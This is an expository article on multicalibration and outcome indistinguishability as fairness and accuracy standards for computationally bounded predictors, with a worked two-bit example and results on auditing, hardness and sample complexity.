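# Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration as standards for computationally bounded predictors

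## Predictions, losses and calibration

Multicalibration and outcome indistinguishability are standards from theoretical computer science for judging a predictor, a rule or program that assigns probabilities to uncertain events, such as a patient surviving five years or a borrower repaying a loan. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration as a notion of fairness for algorithms. Roughly, events to which the predictor gives probability 0.3 should happen about 30% of the time within every group of people that a chosen family of computations can pick out. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) adapted an idea from cryptography to require that no program in a chosen class can distinguish real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the predictor's probabilities.

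Outcome indistinguishability and multicalibration suit predictors with too little computing power to recover the exact probabilities behind events. They build on a few older ideas from statistics and learning theory, which an example with two bits can illustrate.

### Inputs, outcomes and true probabilities

The input x is the information a predictor receives about a case, such as a patient's file or a day's pressure and humidity. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. Some process produces pairs (x, y), and the true probability p\*(x) is the probability, under that process, that y = 1 given x. A predictor is a function f that gives each x a number f(x) between 0 and 1, its estimate of p\*(x).

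The "true" probability p\*(x) needs careful interpretation, because one person's five-year survival is not a repeatable event, and when files are so detailed that no two patients share one, p\*(x) cannot be measured as a frequency. Dwork and colleagues model Nature as choosing a probability for each individual and then drawing the outcome. They allow Nature to be fully deterministic, in which case p\* is 0 or 1 everywhere, and they note that observed outcomes alone cannot settle whether it is. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues make p\* depend on the information available to the algorithm, so adding an entry to a file could change p\*. They also expect p\* to be too complex to learn in most interesting settings.

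In the example, the input consists of two bits, a and b, whose four combinations are equally likely. The outcome y is 1 with frequency 0.2 when both bits are 0, 0.4 when exactly one is 1, and 1.0 when both are 1. The bits could represent two symptoms that each raise the chance of a disease somewhat and together make it certain. Here p\* is a table with four entries.

### Losses

A loss is a penalty that depends on the prediction and the outcome. The squared loss is (y − f(x))², and a predictor's expected squared loss, L(f) = E[(y − f(x))²], is its average over the process that produces the data. Suppose y is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, and the prediction is v. The expected squared loss is then 0.2(1 − v)² + 0.8v² = 0.2 − 0.4v + v². This is lowest at v = 0.2, where it equals 0.16, so a forecaster who wants a low expected loss does best to report the probability she believes.

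Not every plausible penalty works this way. Under the absolute loss |y − v|, the same forecaster has an expected loss of 0.2(1 − v) + 0.8v = 0.2 + 0.6v, which she minimises by predicting 0. A loss is proper if, whenever y = 1 has probability q, the prediction v = q minimises the expected loss. It is strictly proper if no other prediction does as well. The squared loss is strictly proper, and so is the cross-entropy loss common in machine learning, which equals log(1/v) when the event happens and log(1/(1 − v)) when it does not. The zero-one score, which only records whether the outcome predicted to be likelier occurred, is proper but not strictly proper, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. If the true probability is 0.4, for example, every prediction below 0.5 has the same expected score. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as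 rewards to maximise. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), most of the more recent literature minimises scores instead, treating them as losses.

For the squared loss there is an exact account of where the penalty comes from. Write the error y − f(x) as the sum of y − p\*(x) and p\*(x) − f(x), and square it. The cross term averages to zero, because y equals p\*(x) on average at every x. What remains is

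L(f) = E[(f(x) − p\*(x))²] + E[p\*(x)(1 − p\*(x))].

The first term is the average squared distance from the true probabilities. The second does not depend on f, and no predictor with the same inputs can have a loss below it. In the two-bit example it is the average of 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0, which is 0.16. Data on outcomes give an estimate of the sum L(f) but do not directly show how it divides between the two terms. An analyst who measures a loss of 0.17 cannot tell from that number alone whether the predictor is nearly perfect or the event is nearly certain and the predictor is poor.

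### The best predictor in a class

Learning algorithms search a limited class of predictors, such as linear functions, decision trees up to some depth, or neural networks of a given size. A predictor is best-in-class if its expected loss is within a small margin ε of the lowest expected loss in the class. The example illustrates this with three classes, each containing the one before.

The smallest class contains only constants. The constant with the lowest squared loss is the overall frequency of the event, (0.2 + 0.4 + 0.4 + 1.0)/4 = 0.5, and its loss is 0.25.

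The next class is the linear functions w₀ + w₁a + w₂b. The event occurs with average frequency 0.7 when a = 1 and 0.3 when a = 0. Since a and b are independent, the best coefficient on a is the difference, 0.4, and by symmetry the coefficient on b is also 0.4. The fit must average 0.5, so the intercept is 0.5 − 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.1. The predictions are 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9. Each differs from the true probability by 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the unavoidable 0.16, so the loss is 0.17. More data would not remove the extra 0.01, because a linear function with equal coefficients rises in equal steps as the number of 1s among the bits goes from zero to one to two, while the true probability rises by 0.2 and then by 0.6.

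The largest class holds every function of the two bits. Its best member is the four-cell table of the true frequencies, with loss 0.16.

| | a=0, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=0 | a=1, b=1 | Expected squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability p\* | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | |
| Best constant | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Best linear fit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.17 |
| Four-cell table | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.16 |

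A class is realizable if it contains the true probabilities, p\*. In the example, the class of all functions of a and b is realizable, but the classes of constant and linear functions are not. In the realizable case, p\* minimises every strictly proper loss, and Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) observe in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that minimising the squared or cross-entropy loss then brings the predictor close to p\*. They do not expect the classes that people use in practice to be realizable. When a class is not realizable, its best predictor can depend on the loss. Fitting the linear class in the example by cross-entropy instead of squared loss changes the best predictions to roughly 0.13, 0.56, 0.56 and 1.00.

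A reasoner that is part of the world it predicts is almost bound to be in the non-realizable case because of its size. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use "realizable" for the case where the reasoner's initial hypotheses include the true world and give it at least some probability. They argue that, for a reasoner inside that world, a fully detailed hypothesis would have to include a model of the reasoner as large as the reasoner itself. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) gives a precise example. AIXI, an idealised agent due to Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that meets a weak condition of computability but does not meet that condition itself, so a world with a second AIXI in it may lie outside the first one's hypotheses. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) provides a formal exception by constructing a class of environments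 that can contain Bayesian agents as powerful as the predictor, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that agents of this kind need unlimited processing power. They add that, without realizability, a Bayesian reasoner's total logarithmic loss still exceeds that of each hypothesis it considered by at most a fixed margin. Its probabilities may still fail to be calibrated.

### Calibration

A predictor is calibrated if, for every probability v it assigns, the event occurs in a fraction v of the cases given that probability. With real data, this is required only approximately. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, for instance, allow a gap of up to α between v and the average true probability of those cases, and exempt a fraction α of the cases.

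Calibration differs from accuracy. The constant prediction of 0.5 in the example is perfectly calibrated because the event occurs in half of all cases, but it gives a patient with no symptoms the same probability as a patient who is certain to be ill. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) notes that predicting the overall frequency can be perfectly calibrated and still uninformative. Weather forecasters have long been able to make such a forecast from the climatological record, for example from past temperatures for the same date. Gneiting and Raftery describe it as calibrated by construction but often lacking in sharpness, their term for how concentrated a forecast is.

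The best linear fit has the opposite fault. When it predicts 0.1, the event occurs with frequency 0.2. When it predicts 0.5, the frequency is 0.4, and when it predicts 0.9, the event always occurs. So the member of the linear class with the lowest squared loss is not calibrated, although the class does contain calibrated predictors. One is the constant 0.5. Another ignores b and predicts 0.3 when a = 0 and 0.7 when a = 1, with a loss of 0.21.

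A second way to divide the expected value of a proper loss is the standard decomposition into a calibration error and a refinement error, which *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) sets out. For the squared loss, let r(x) be the frequency of the event among all cases that receive the same prediction as x. The calibration error is the average of (f(x) − r(x))². The refinement error is the average of r(x)(1 − r(x)), which is the loss that would remain if each prediction were replaced by r(x). The constant 0.5 has calibration error 0 and refinement error 0.25, while the linear fit has calibration error 0.01 and refinement error 0.16. The linear fit separates the cases as well as the four-cell table does, and only its predicted values are off.

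This suggests keeping the linear fit and relabelling its outputs, turning 0.1 into 0.2, 0.5 into 0.4 and 0.9 into 1.0. The result is the four-cell table, and the loss falls from 0.17 to 0.16. In *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?*, Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove the general result that, for any strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its outputs lowers its expected loss. If the predictor is calibrated, the event has frequency v among the cases that receive v, so by the definition of a proper loss no other number can do better there. If the frequency among those cases differs from v, replacing v with the frequency lowers the loss. Minimising the loss inside the linear class did not find the relabelled predictor because the class does not contain it.

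Błasiok and colleagues show that the failure also occurs in logistic regression, one of the most common methods in statistics, which fits an S-shaped curve to the data by minimising cross-entropy. In their example the two outcomes are equally likely. When y = 0, x is uniform between −3 and 1, and when y = 1, it is uniform between −1 and 3. Where the ranges overlap, between −1 and 1, the true probability is one half throughout, but the fitted curve rises. A constant prediction of 0.5 would be perfectly calibrated, but logistic regression does not choose it because the rising curve has a lower loss. They mention that the user guide of scikit-learn, a widely used software library, nevertheless states that its logistic regression gives well calibrated predictions by default because it optimises this loss directly.

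### Three standards

A predictor f can be held to any of three standards. It is near the truth if f(x) differs little from p\*(x) on average over the inputs. It is best in its class if its expected loss is close to the lowest in a fixed class of predictors. It passes every test in a class of functions c with values from −1 to 1 if, for each c, the average of the product c(x, f(x))(y − f(x)) is within a set tolerance of zero.

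## Multicalibration, or calibration in every group a test can pick out

The constant prediction of 0.5 in the two-bit example is calibrated only because its errors cancel. On average it is 0.2 too low for patients with a = 1 and 0.2 too high for patients with a = 0. Multicalibration exposes such errors by checking calibration within every group in a class the designer fixes in advance.

### Groups

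Hébert-Johnson and colleagues start from a collection of groups, where each group S is a set of inputs that a simple computation can identify, such as a conjunction of four attributes or a small decision tree. Groups may overlap, and they need not be defined by sensitive attributes such as race or sex.

A predictor is multiaccurate for the collection, with error α, if in every group the average prediction is within α of the average true probability. It is multicalibrated if, in every group and for every value v, the members who receive the prediction v have an average true probability within α of v. The exemption for a fraction α of the cases now applies inside each group, because few members may receive a given value.

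*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) introduced calibrated multiaccuracy, a condition weaker than multicalibration and stronger than multiaccuracy. It requires calibration over the whole population and multiaccuracy on the groups, but allows miscalibration within a group. It takes about as much computation as multiaccuracy and still makes a predictor useful for a whole family of losses. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that calibrated multiaccuracy is equivalent in power to a version of outcome indistinguishability built around such a family.

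The choice of groups determines how strict these definitions are. If every subset of the population counted as a group, only near-perfect predictions would qualify, and nobody can learn those from a small sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe an auditor who, after the outcomes are known, finds a group that did much better than predicted. The learner may have been lazy and missed something about these people, or the people may have been lucky. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore hold the learner responsible only for groups that an efficient computation could have identified from the data beforehand.

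They illustrate the point with rain. A forecaster gives each of ten days next winter a 0.8 chance of rain, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was far too high on the two dry days, and a mayor who depends on tourists might complain about them. But nothing distinguished those days from the others in advance. Membership in a group must depend only on the input, so the dry days don't count as a group.

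### The same requirement as a list of tests

Tests express these definitions in a single form. Take a group S and a value v, and let c(x, f(x)) be 1 when x is in S and f(x) = v, and 0 otherwise. Then

E[c(x, f(x))(y − f(x))] = Pr(x in S and f(x) = v) × (E[y | x in S and f(x) = v] − v).

The violation is therefore the calibration gap in one cell of the group, multiplied by the share of the population in that cell. Because y equals p\*(x) on average at every x, y can replace p\*(x) in the formula, so an auditor can estimate the violation from inputs, predictions and outcomes alone.

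Tests on single cells can miss large errors. If a predictor spreads its outputs over thousands of distinct values, each cell is tiny and each violation negligible, however wrong the predictions are. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues anticipated this problem and measured the error relative to the size of the cell. A single test can also solve it by covering all the values at once. Let w(v) be 1 if outcomes in the cell for v average above v, and −1 if they average below. The violation of the test that multiplies membership of S by w(f(x)) is the sum, over all v, of the absolute gap times the cell's share of the population, so the small violations add up.

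*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this with tests of the form g(x)·w(f(x)), where g comes from the class of groups and w is a weight that depends on the prediction. Different choices of g and w give the different standards.

| Standard | Tests the predictor must pass |
|---|---|
| Calibration | w(f(x)) for every weight w |
| Multiaccuracy | g(x) for every group g |
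| Calibrated multiaccuracy | every g(x) and every w(f(x)), separately |
| Multicalibration | every product g(x)·w(f(x)) |
| Swap multicalibration | products in which the group may change with the predicted value |

The general test c(x, f(x)), which Błasiok and colleagues use, need not split into such a product. It can pick out one group among the inputs that receive a prediction of 0.3 and an unrelated group among those that receive 0.7, as swap multicalibration allows. Swap multicalibration is at least as strong as ordinary multicalibration, and the difference affects the resources auditing requires.

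### Auditing the two-bit predictors

Let the class contain the whole population and the four groups a = 0, a = 1, b = 0 and b = 1. The constant prediction 0.5 is calibrated but not multiaccurate, because the outcome has frequency 0.7 in the group a = 1.

The linear fit, with predictions 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, has the opposite pattern. In the group a = 1 its average prediction is (0.5 + 0.9)/2 = 0.7, which matches the outcomes, and the other groups match in the same way. At the minimum of the squared loss, the derivative with respect to the coefficient on a, −2E[a(y − f(x))], must be zero, so least squares makes the predictor pass a test for each of its input features. Gopalan and colleagues note that minimising the squared or logistic loss over linear combinations of the groups gives multiaccuracy. It does not guarantee calibration. Here, the weight that is 1 at the predictions 0.1 and 0.9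 and −1 at 0.5 has a violation of 0.1.

A predictor can also pass both kinds of test and still fail multicalibration. One example is a predictor that uses only b, when the four inputs are still equally likely but the true probabilities are changed to those in the table below.

| | a=0, b=0 | a=1, b=0 | a=0, b=1 | a=1, b=1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Prediction | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

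The predictor is calibrated, because the outcome has frequency (0.2 + 0.4)/2 = 0.3 among the cases that receive 0.3 and frequency 0.7 among those that receive 0.7. It is also multiaccurate, because the average prediction and the average outcome are both 0.5 in each of the groups a = 0 and a = 1. But within the group a = 1, the outcome occurs 40% of the time after a prediction of 0.3 and 60% of the time after a prediction of 0.7, so the predictions are too extreme by 0.1. For the group a = 0, they are too close to 0.5 by the same amount. The test that equals 1 on members of a = 1 who receive 0.3, −1 on members who receive 0.7, and 0 on everyone else has violation 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.05.

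A much simpler weight also exposes the fault. Gopalan and colleagues define a hierarchy of standards in which the weights are powers of the prediction, and the second level uses only w = 1 and w(f(x)) = f(x). They prove that if a predictor meets the second-level standard, its average squared prediction in every group is no larger than the average squared true probability, up to the tolerance. In the group a = 1, the average squared prediction is 0.29 and the average squared true probability is 0.26, so the predictor cannot meet this standard. An auditor cannot check the inequality directly, because the true probabilities are never observed, but can check the tests that imply it.

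### Audit and update

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues achieve multicalibration by repeatedly correcting a predictor. An auditor searches the class for a test that the current predictor fails, the algorithm shifts the predictions in the direction that reduces the error, and the auditor searches again. The algorithm stops when the auditor finds no such test.

One short calculation shows why it must stop. Suppose the auditor finds a test c, and let β = E[c(x, f(x))(y − f(x))], which may be positive or negative. Replace f by f + βc. Its loss is

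L(f + βc) = L(f) − 2β·E[c(y − f)] + β²·E[c²] = L(f) − 2β² + β²·E[c²] ≤ L(f) − β².

The last step holds because c lies between −1 and 1, so c² is at most 1. If the update pushes some predictions outside the range from 0 to 1, the algorithm moves them to the nearer end. This can only lower the loss further, since a prediction of 1, for example, is closer than 1.1 to both possible outcomes, 0 and 1. A violation of size β therefore always permits an update that cuts the squared loss by at least β².

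The constant predictor 0.5 has a loss of exactly 1/4 on any data. If every update repairs a violation larger than ε, each one lowers the loss by more than ε². The loss cannot fall below zero, so an algorithm that starts from this predictor makes fewer than 1/(4ε²) updates, or fewer than 100 when the tolerance ε is 0.05. The bound does not depend on the number of tests or on how complicated the true probabilities are. The algorithm can also start from an existing model, and the repairs never increase that model's loss.

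For the original two-bit example, starting from 0.5, the algorithm could proceed as follows.

| Test found | Violation | Predictions for (a, b) = 00, 01, 10, 11 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 if a = 1, otherwise −1 | 0.2 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.21 |
| 1 if b = 1, otherwise −1 | 0.2 | 0.1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.17 |
| 1 if f(x) is 0.1 or 0.9, −1 if it is 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 1.0 | 0.16 |

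Two updates produce the linear fit, and the third takes it to the true probabilities, lowering the loss by 0.1² = 0.01. The intermediate predictor with values 0.3 and 0.7 is calibrated, but the linear fit that replaces it is not, so an update can make the predictor fail a test it used to pass. The algorithm still can't return to an earlier predictor, because every update lowers the loss. In larger problems it stops at the first predictor that passes every test in the class, which is usually still far from the true probabilities.

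Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' version of the algorithm rounds predictions to a grid and goes through each combination of group and grid interval in turn. When the average outcome in one of these cells differs from the average prediction, the algorithm shifts all the predictions in the cell by the difference. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) cites this rounding, which such algorithms repeat at every step, as one reason practical tools for multicalibration are hard to build. Some discretisation seems unavoidable as long as the multicalibration condition refers to the predictor's own output.

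Algorithms that work another way can need a different number of rounds. *Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (2026) analyses a procedure in which each new query is a weighted average of earlier queries and the newest answer. The procedure takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds to reach swap multicalibration when the weights w must vary smoothly with the prediction, and 1/ε³ without that restriction. Examples show that it cannot do better, even when there are no groups and the only aim is calibration. The starting predictor may also be the only smoothly calibrated one it passes through, so it has to finish by choosing at random among its iterates.

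The repaired predictor is the starting predictor followed by one correction per update, so its size grows with the number of updates. Each correction checks whether x belongs to a group and whether the current prediction lies in an interval. If a circuit of size s can decide membership of each group, and every group holds at least a share γ of the population, then Hébert-Johnson and colleagues obtain a multicalibrated predictor of size proportional to s/(α⁴γ). This holds for any p\*, including one that no small circuit can compute. A bounded predictor can therefore meet the standard whenever the groups are simple and not too small.

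### Small groups

A violation is a gap times a share of the population, so a fixed tolerance protects large groups much better than small ones. With a tolerance of 0.01, the average prediction can be off by at most 0.02 for half the population, but by up to 0.5 for a group that makes up 2% of it. A group smaller than 1% of the population passes whatever predictions its members receive.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead require the same error α within each group and set a minimum share γ for the groups covered. This increases the number of updates and the amount of data needed. Correcting a gap of α in a cell with share m cuts the loss by about mα². For multiaccuracy, the cell is the entire group, so m is at least γ and the algorithm makes at most on the order of 1/(α²γ) updates. For multicalibration with a grid of width α, the smallest cell that matters has a share of about α²γ, and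 the bound rises to the order of 1/(α⁴γ).

Their bounds on the number of labelled examples grow in a similar way, as 1/(α²γ) for multiaccuracy and 1/(α^5.5 γ^1.5) for multicalibration, each multiplied by the logarithm of the number of groups. Lowering the minimum share γ from 10% to 1% multiplies the first bound by 10 and the second by about 32. They also concede that the guarantee means little for a group whose members' records contain little information. If the records show only that someone belongs to the group, no algorithm can tell its creditworthy members from the rest.

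### How hard it is to find a failed test

The bound on the number of updates doesn't include the work of finding each failed test. Checking the groups one at a time takes time proportional to their number, and a rich class may contain more groups than any computer could list.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a faster search amounts to solving a known problem, weak agnostic learning. The learner receives inputs with labels between −1 and 1. If some function in the class correlates with the labels, meaning that its average product with them exceeds a threshold, the learner must return a function that also correlates with them, perhaps less strongly. The returned function may lie outside the class. "Agnostic" means that the labels can follow any pattern.

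Such a learner can serve as a fast auditor. The algorithm first calibrates the predictor overall, which is easy. It then labels each input whose prediction lies near some value v with half its prediction error, and labels all other inputs 0. If a group is miscalibrated at v, its membership function correlates with these labels or their negatives, so the learner returns a correlated function h. The algorithm updates with h in place of c, which works because the calculation above does not require c to belong to the class.

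The reduction in the other direction shows that the problem is unavoidable. Suppose someone can produce multicalibrated predictors for a class, and she receives labels y that average roughly zero but correlate with some group S in the class. She trains a multicalibrated predictor f on the labels, with values from −1 to 1, and returns the sign of f(x). Because f is calibrated, the average of sign(f(x))·y is close to the average of |f(x)|, which is at least the contribution of S to the average of f. Because f is accurate on S, that contribution is close to the contribution of S to the average label, which is large by assumption. The sign of f therefore correlates with the labels. The argument needs only calibration over the whole population and accuracy on S, so the same obstacle applies to calibrated multiaccuracy for the same class.

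Parities show how hard the search can be. Let x consist of n random bits, and for a set T of positions let the parity of T be 1 if an even number of the bits in T are 1, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the outcome has probability 0.9 when the parity of one particular set T is 1 and 0.1 when it is −1, and the auditor does not know T. The constant prediction 0.5 is calibrated. The test given by the parity of T has a violation of 0.4, but every other parity has a violation of zero, even if its set differs from T in a single position. The violation therefore doesn't show whether a wrong guess is close to T, so the auditor can't use it to improve a guess step by step.

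With 100 bits there are about 10³⁰ parities to try. About a thousand examples are enough for the right parity to stand out, so the difficulty is computational. Without noise, each example would give one linear equation about T, and Gaussian elimination would easily solve the system. With this noise, no known algorithm runs in time polynomial in n, and some cryptographic schemes rely on the assumption that none exists. The multicalibrated predictor itself is small, since it only has to compute one parity and answer 0.9 or 0.1. In the two-bit example, the error of the linear fit is exactly 0.1 times the parity of the two bits, but an auditor there has only four parities to try.

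The parity class is an extreme case, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, any algorithm for arbitrary classes must have a running time that grows at least as fast as some fixed power of the number of groups. In practice, the difficulty for a given class depends on whether a good learning algorithm for it exists. Even with such an algorithm, an auditor may miss failures that its learner cannot find. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) therefore distinguishes the class that the auditor searches during training from the class on which the finished predictor is multicalibrated, which earlier work had often treated as the same.

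Checking a finished predictor can be harder than building one. Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, considers a regulator who wants to estimate the multicalibration error of a model that someone else trained. The regulator has an empirical risk minimisation (ERM) oracle, which takes weighted inputs and returns the group in the class with the largest weighted sum. For the swap error, she can treat each predicted value separately, which takes 2m calls for m values. For the ordinary error, she needs a single group for all the values, together with the worst of the 2^m patterns of signs across them. Okoroafor proves that for some classes even approximating the ordinary error is NP-hard, although the oracle runs in linear time. This is consistent with the equivalence with weak agnostic learning, because someone building a predictor can aim for the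 stronger swap condition, whose violations are easy to find. The regulator cannot just check the swap condition, because a model that fails it may still satisfy the ordinary one.

### How many examples it takes

Suppose the examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution. The first difficulty is that the cells depend on the predictor, which depends on the data. An algorithm that repeatedly checks the same sample, choosing each check based on earlier answers, may overfit to that sample. Drawing fresh examples for every update would avoid this but require far more data. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead submit each current average as a guess to a mechanism that merely confirms the guess if it is close and otherwise returns a slightly noisy estimate. The mechanism satisfies differential privacy, which guarantees that no single record has much influence on the answers. Results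 on privacy then imply that the conclusions carry over to new cases.

Later work measures a predictor's error in a group by multiplying the absolute gap at each predicted value by the share of cases with that value and adding up the results, then takes the worst group. By this measure, the original algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε⁷ examples to reach an error of ε. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that the best possible rate is 1/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, when the number of groups grows at most polynomially in 1/ε. For ε = 0.01, that is a million examples instead of 10¹⁴, ignoring constants and logarithms. Calibration alone takes about 1/ε² examples, because the learner can estimate the overall frequency and predict it for everyone. If the number of groups stays fixed while ε shrinks, 1/ε² is also enough for multicalibration, because the groups divide the population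 into a fixed number of pieces and the learner can estimate a frequency for each.

The proof that multicalibration needs about 1/ε³ samples uses about 1/ε inputs in a row. The true probability rises along the row, with a hidden nudge of about ε up or down at each input. If several inputs receive the same prediction, it is therefore too high for those on the left and too low for those on the right. A group that separates left from right at the proper place would reveal the error, and a small family of groups, far fewer than 1/ε, can approximate every such cut. A predictor that passes the tests for these groups must therefore be close enough to the truth everywhere to reveal the hidden nudges. Learning each nudge is like finding the bias of a coin to within ε, which takes about 1/ε² flips, and there are about 1/ε coins, so the total is about 1/ε³. The argument covers randomized predictors as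 well. Earlier lower bounds did not, and the best of them was 1/ε^2.5, for deterministic predictors and the weaker requirement of calibrated multiaccuracy. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) also finds a tension between calibration and multiaccuracy, so that achieving both takes more samples even for a class with a single function.

The algorithm that attained 1/ε³ produced a randomized predictor, which draws a new forecast each time it is used, so two patients with identical files could receive different risk estimates. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, explain why fixing the random draws in advance can fail. Suppose two inputs are equally common, and the outcome is always 0 for the first and always 1 for the second. On the first input, the predictor forecasts 1/3 with probability 2/3 and 2/3 with probability 1/3.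 On the second, these probabilities are swapped. This predictor is perfectly calibrated, but if each input is permanently assigned one of these two forecasts, the calibration error is at least 1/6.

Fixing the draws would do no harm if no input ever appeared twice. If an input appeared very often, the learner could estimate its outcome frequency directly. At the target sample size, many inputs may fall between these cases. Noarov and Roth build a confidence interval for each input, narrow for recurring inputs and trivial for unseen ones, and allow the randomized predictor to choose only values near that interval. This leaves so little randomness that the draws can be fixed. Their deterministic predictor matches the 1/ε³ rate, where the best earlier deterministic method needed about 1/ε⁶ samples.

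The same paper attributes the extra factor of 1/ε to the number of tests. For any fixed list of N tests c(x, f(x)), Noarov and Roth need only about log(N)/ε² examples. Full multicalibration on a grid of about 1/ε values includes a test for each of the roughly 2^(1/ε) patterns of signs on that grid, and the logarithm of that number is of order 1/ε.

These algorithms go through the groups one by one, which is impossible for a large class. Okoroafor gives an algorithm that uses an ERM oracle instead, for a class of VC dimension d (the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can divide in every possible way). It needs about d/ε³ examples, while a learner with unlimited computing time needs about 1/ε³ + d/ε². When d lies between about 1/ε and a fixed power of 1/ε, any learner that calls the oracle only polynomially many times needs at least d/ε³ examples, up to logarithmic factors. If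 d = 1/ε², for example, such a learner needs about 1/ε⁵ examples, compared with 1/ε⁴ for one with unlimited computing time.

Multicalibration also needs more samples when a predictor reports more than one number per case. Gopalan and colleagues note that with several possible outcomes, the sample bound for full multicalibration grows exponentially in the number of outcomes, while the bound for multiaccuracy stays near 1/α². Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties*, study forecasts of linked quantities, such as the mean, variance and skewness of a patient's stay in hospital. Variance cannot in general be calibrated alone. Suppose one kind of patient always stays one day, another always stays two, and the two kinds are equally common. The variance is zero for each kind but 1/4 for both together, so no forecast of variance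 alone can be right for each kind and for the whole. Forecasting the mean as well removes the conflict, because the two kinds then receive different predictions. For k quantities linked in this way, Lu and colleagues prove matching upper and lower sample bounds of order 1/ε^(k+2), up to logarithmic factors, or 1/ε⁵ for mean, variance and skewness together.

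## Outcome indistinguishability, or predictions no distinguisher can refute

Multicalibration compares a predictor's probabilities with outcome frequencies in groups of patients. Outcome indistinguishability (OI), the standard of Dwork and colleagues, instead tests whether a class of programs can tell outcomes generated from the predictor apart from real ones.

### Real and simulated outcomes

Draw a case x from the population and let y be its real outcome. Let y′ be a simulated outcome, which is 1 with probability f(x). A distinguisher A receives the case, one of the two outcomes and possibly some access to the predictor, and then accepts or rejects. The predictor satisfies OI with tolerance ε if every distinguisher in the class meets the condition

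|Pr[A(x, y; f) accepts] − Pr[A(x, y′; f) accepts]| ≤ ε.

The left-hand side is the distinguisher's advantage. The cases come from the same population in both terms, so the terms can differ only because of the outcomes. Accepting does not mean judging an outcome real or simulated, so only the size of the gap between the two acceptance rates matters. If a distinguisher accepts 60% of real outcomes, accepting 50% of simulated ones counts against the predictor as much as accepting 70%.

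A short calculation turns a distinguisher into a test of the kind used for multicalibration. Let A(x, 1) be 1 if the distinguisher accepts case x with outcome 1, and 0 if it rejects, and define A(x, 0) in the same way. For a given x, the probability of accepting the real outcome is A(x, 0) + p\*(x)(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0)). For the simulated outcome, f(x) replaces p\*(x). Subtracting and averaging over x gives

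advantage = |E[(A(x, 1) − A(x, 0))(y − f(x))]|.

The advantage of a distinguisher A is the violation of the test c = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0), which takes the values −1, 0 and 1. Conversely, any test c gives a randomised distinguisher that accepts with probability (1 + c)/2 when the outcome is 1 and (1 − c)/2 when it is 0. The advantage of this distinguisher is the violation of c.

The linear fit from the two-bit example, with predictions 0.1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, passes one distinguisher's test and fails another's. The first distinguisher accepts when a = 1 and the outcome is 1. It accepts 35% of real cases and 35% of simulated ones, so its advantage is zero. The second accepts outcome 1 when the two bits are equal and outcome 0 when they differ. It accepts 60% of real cases and 50% of simulated ones, and its advantage of 0.1 is the violation that led to the last update in the previous section.

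Hu, Peale and Reingold (2022), in *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability*, note that no advantage can exceed the average distance between f(x) and p\*(x), and that the largest advantage equals this distance when every distinguisher is allowed. The distinguisher that attains it accepts outcome 1 wherever p\* is above f and outcome 0 elsewhere, so constructing it requires knowing where the predictor is wrong. A smaller class of distinguishers is less strict but lets the designer choose which errors matter. Hu and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must detect obstructions. An overall error of 1% might fall entirely on large obstructions, which may appear in fewer than 1% of scenes. They would sometimes prefer a predictor at distance 0.2 from p\* with a largest advantage of 0.01 to one for which both are 0.1.

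### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues distinguish four versions of OI by what the distinguisher may learn about the predictor. They give the example of a medical board that audits a program for estimating five-year survival. The board receives historical files with either the actual outcomes or outcomes drawn from the program's predictions.

With no access, the board sees only the file and the outcome. With sample access, it also sees the program's prediction for that patient. With oracle access, it can also run the program on any other patient, perhaps to examine how the program treats similar people. With code access, it can read the program itself. Each level includes the powers of the one before, provided that a board with code access has enough computing time to run the program.

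The extra strength of oracle access comes from queries that depend on the case at hand. Suppose the board first queries the program, summarizes its findings in t bits, and then sees only files, outcomes and predictions. Each of the 2^t possible summaries can be built into its own distinguisher. If a predictor satisfies sample-access OI for all these distinguishers, the board cannot refute it, whatever the queries revealed. Dwork and colleagues prove this for distinguishers implemented as circuits, and the distinguishers with built-in summaries are no larger than the original ones.

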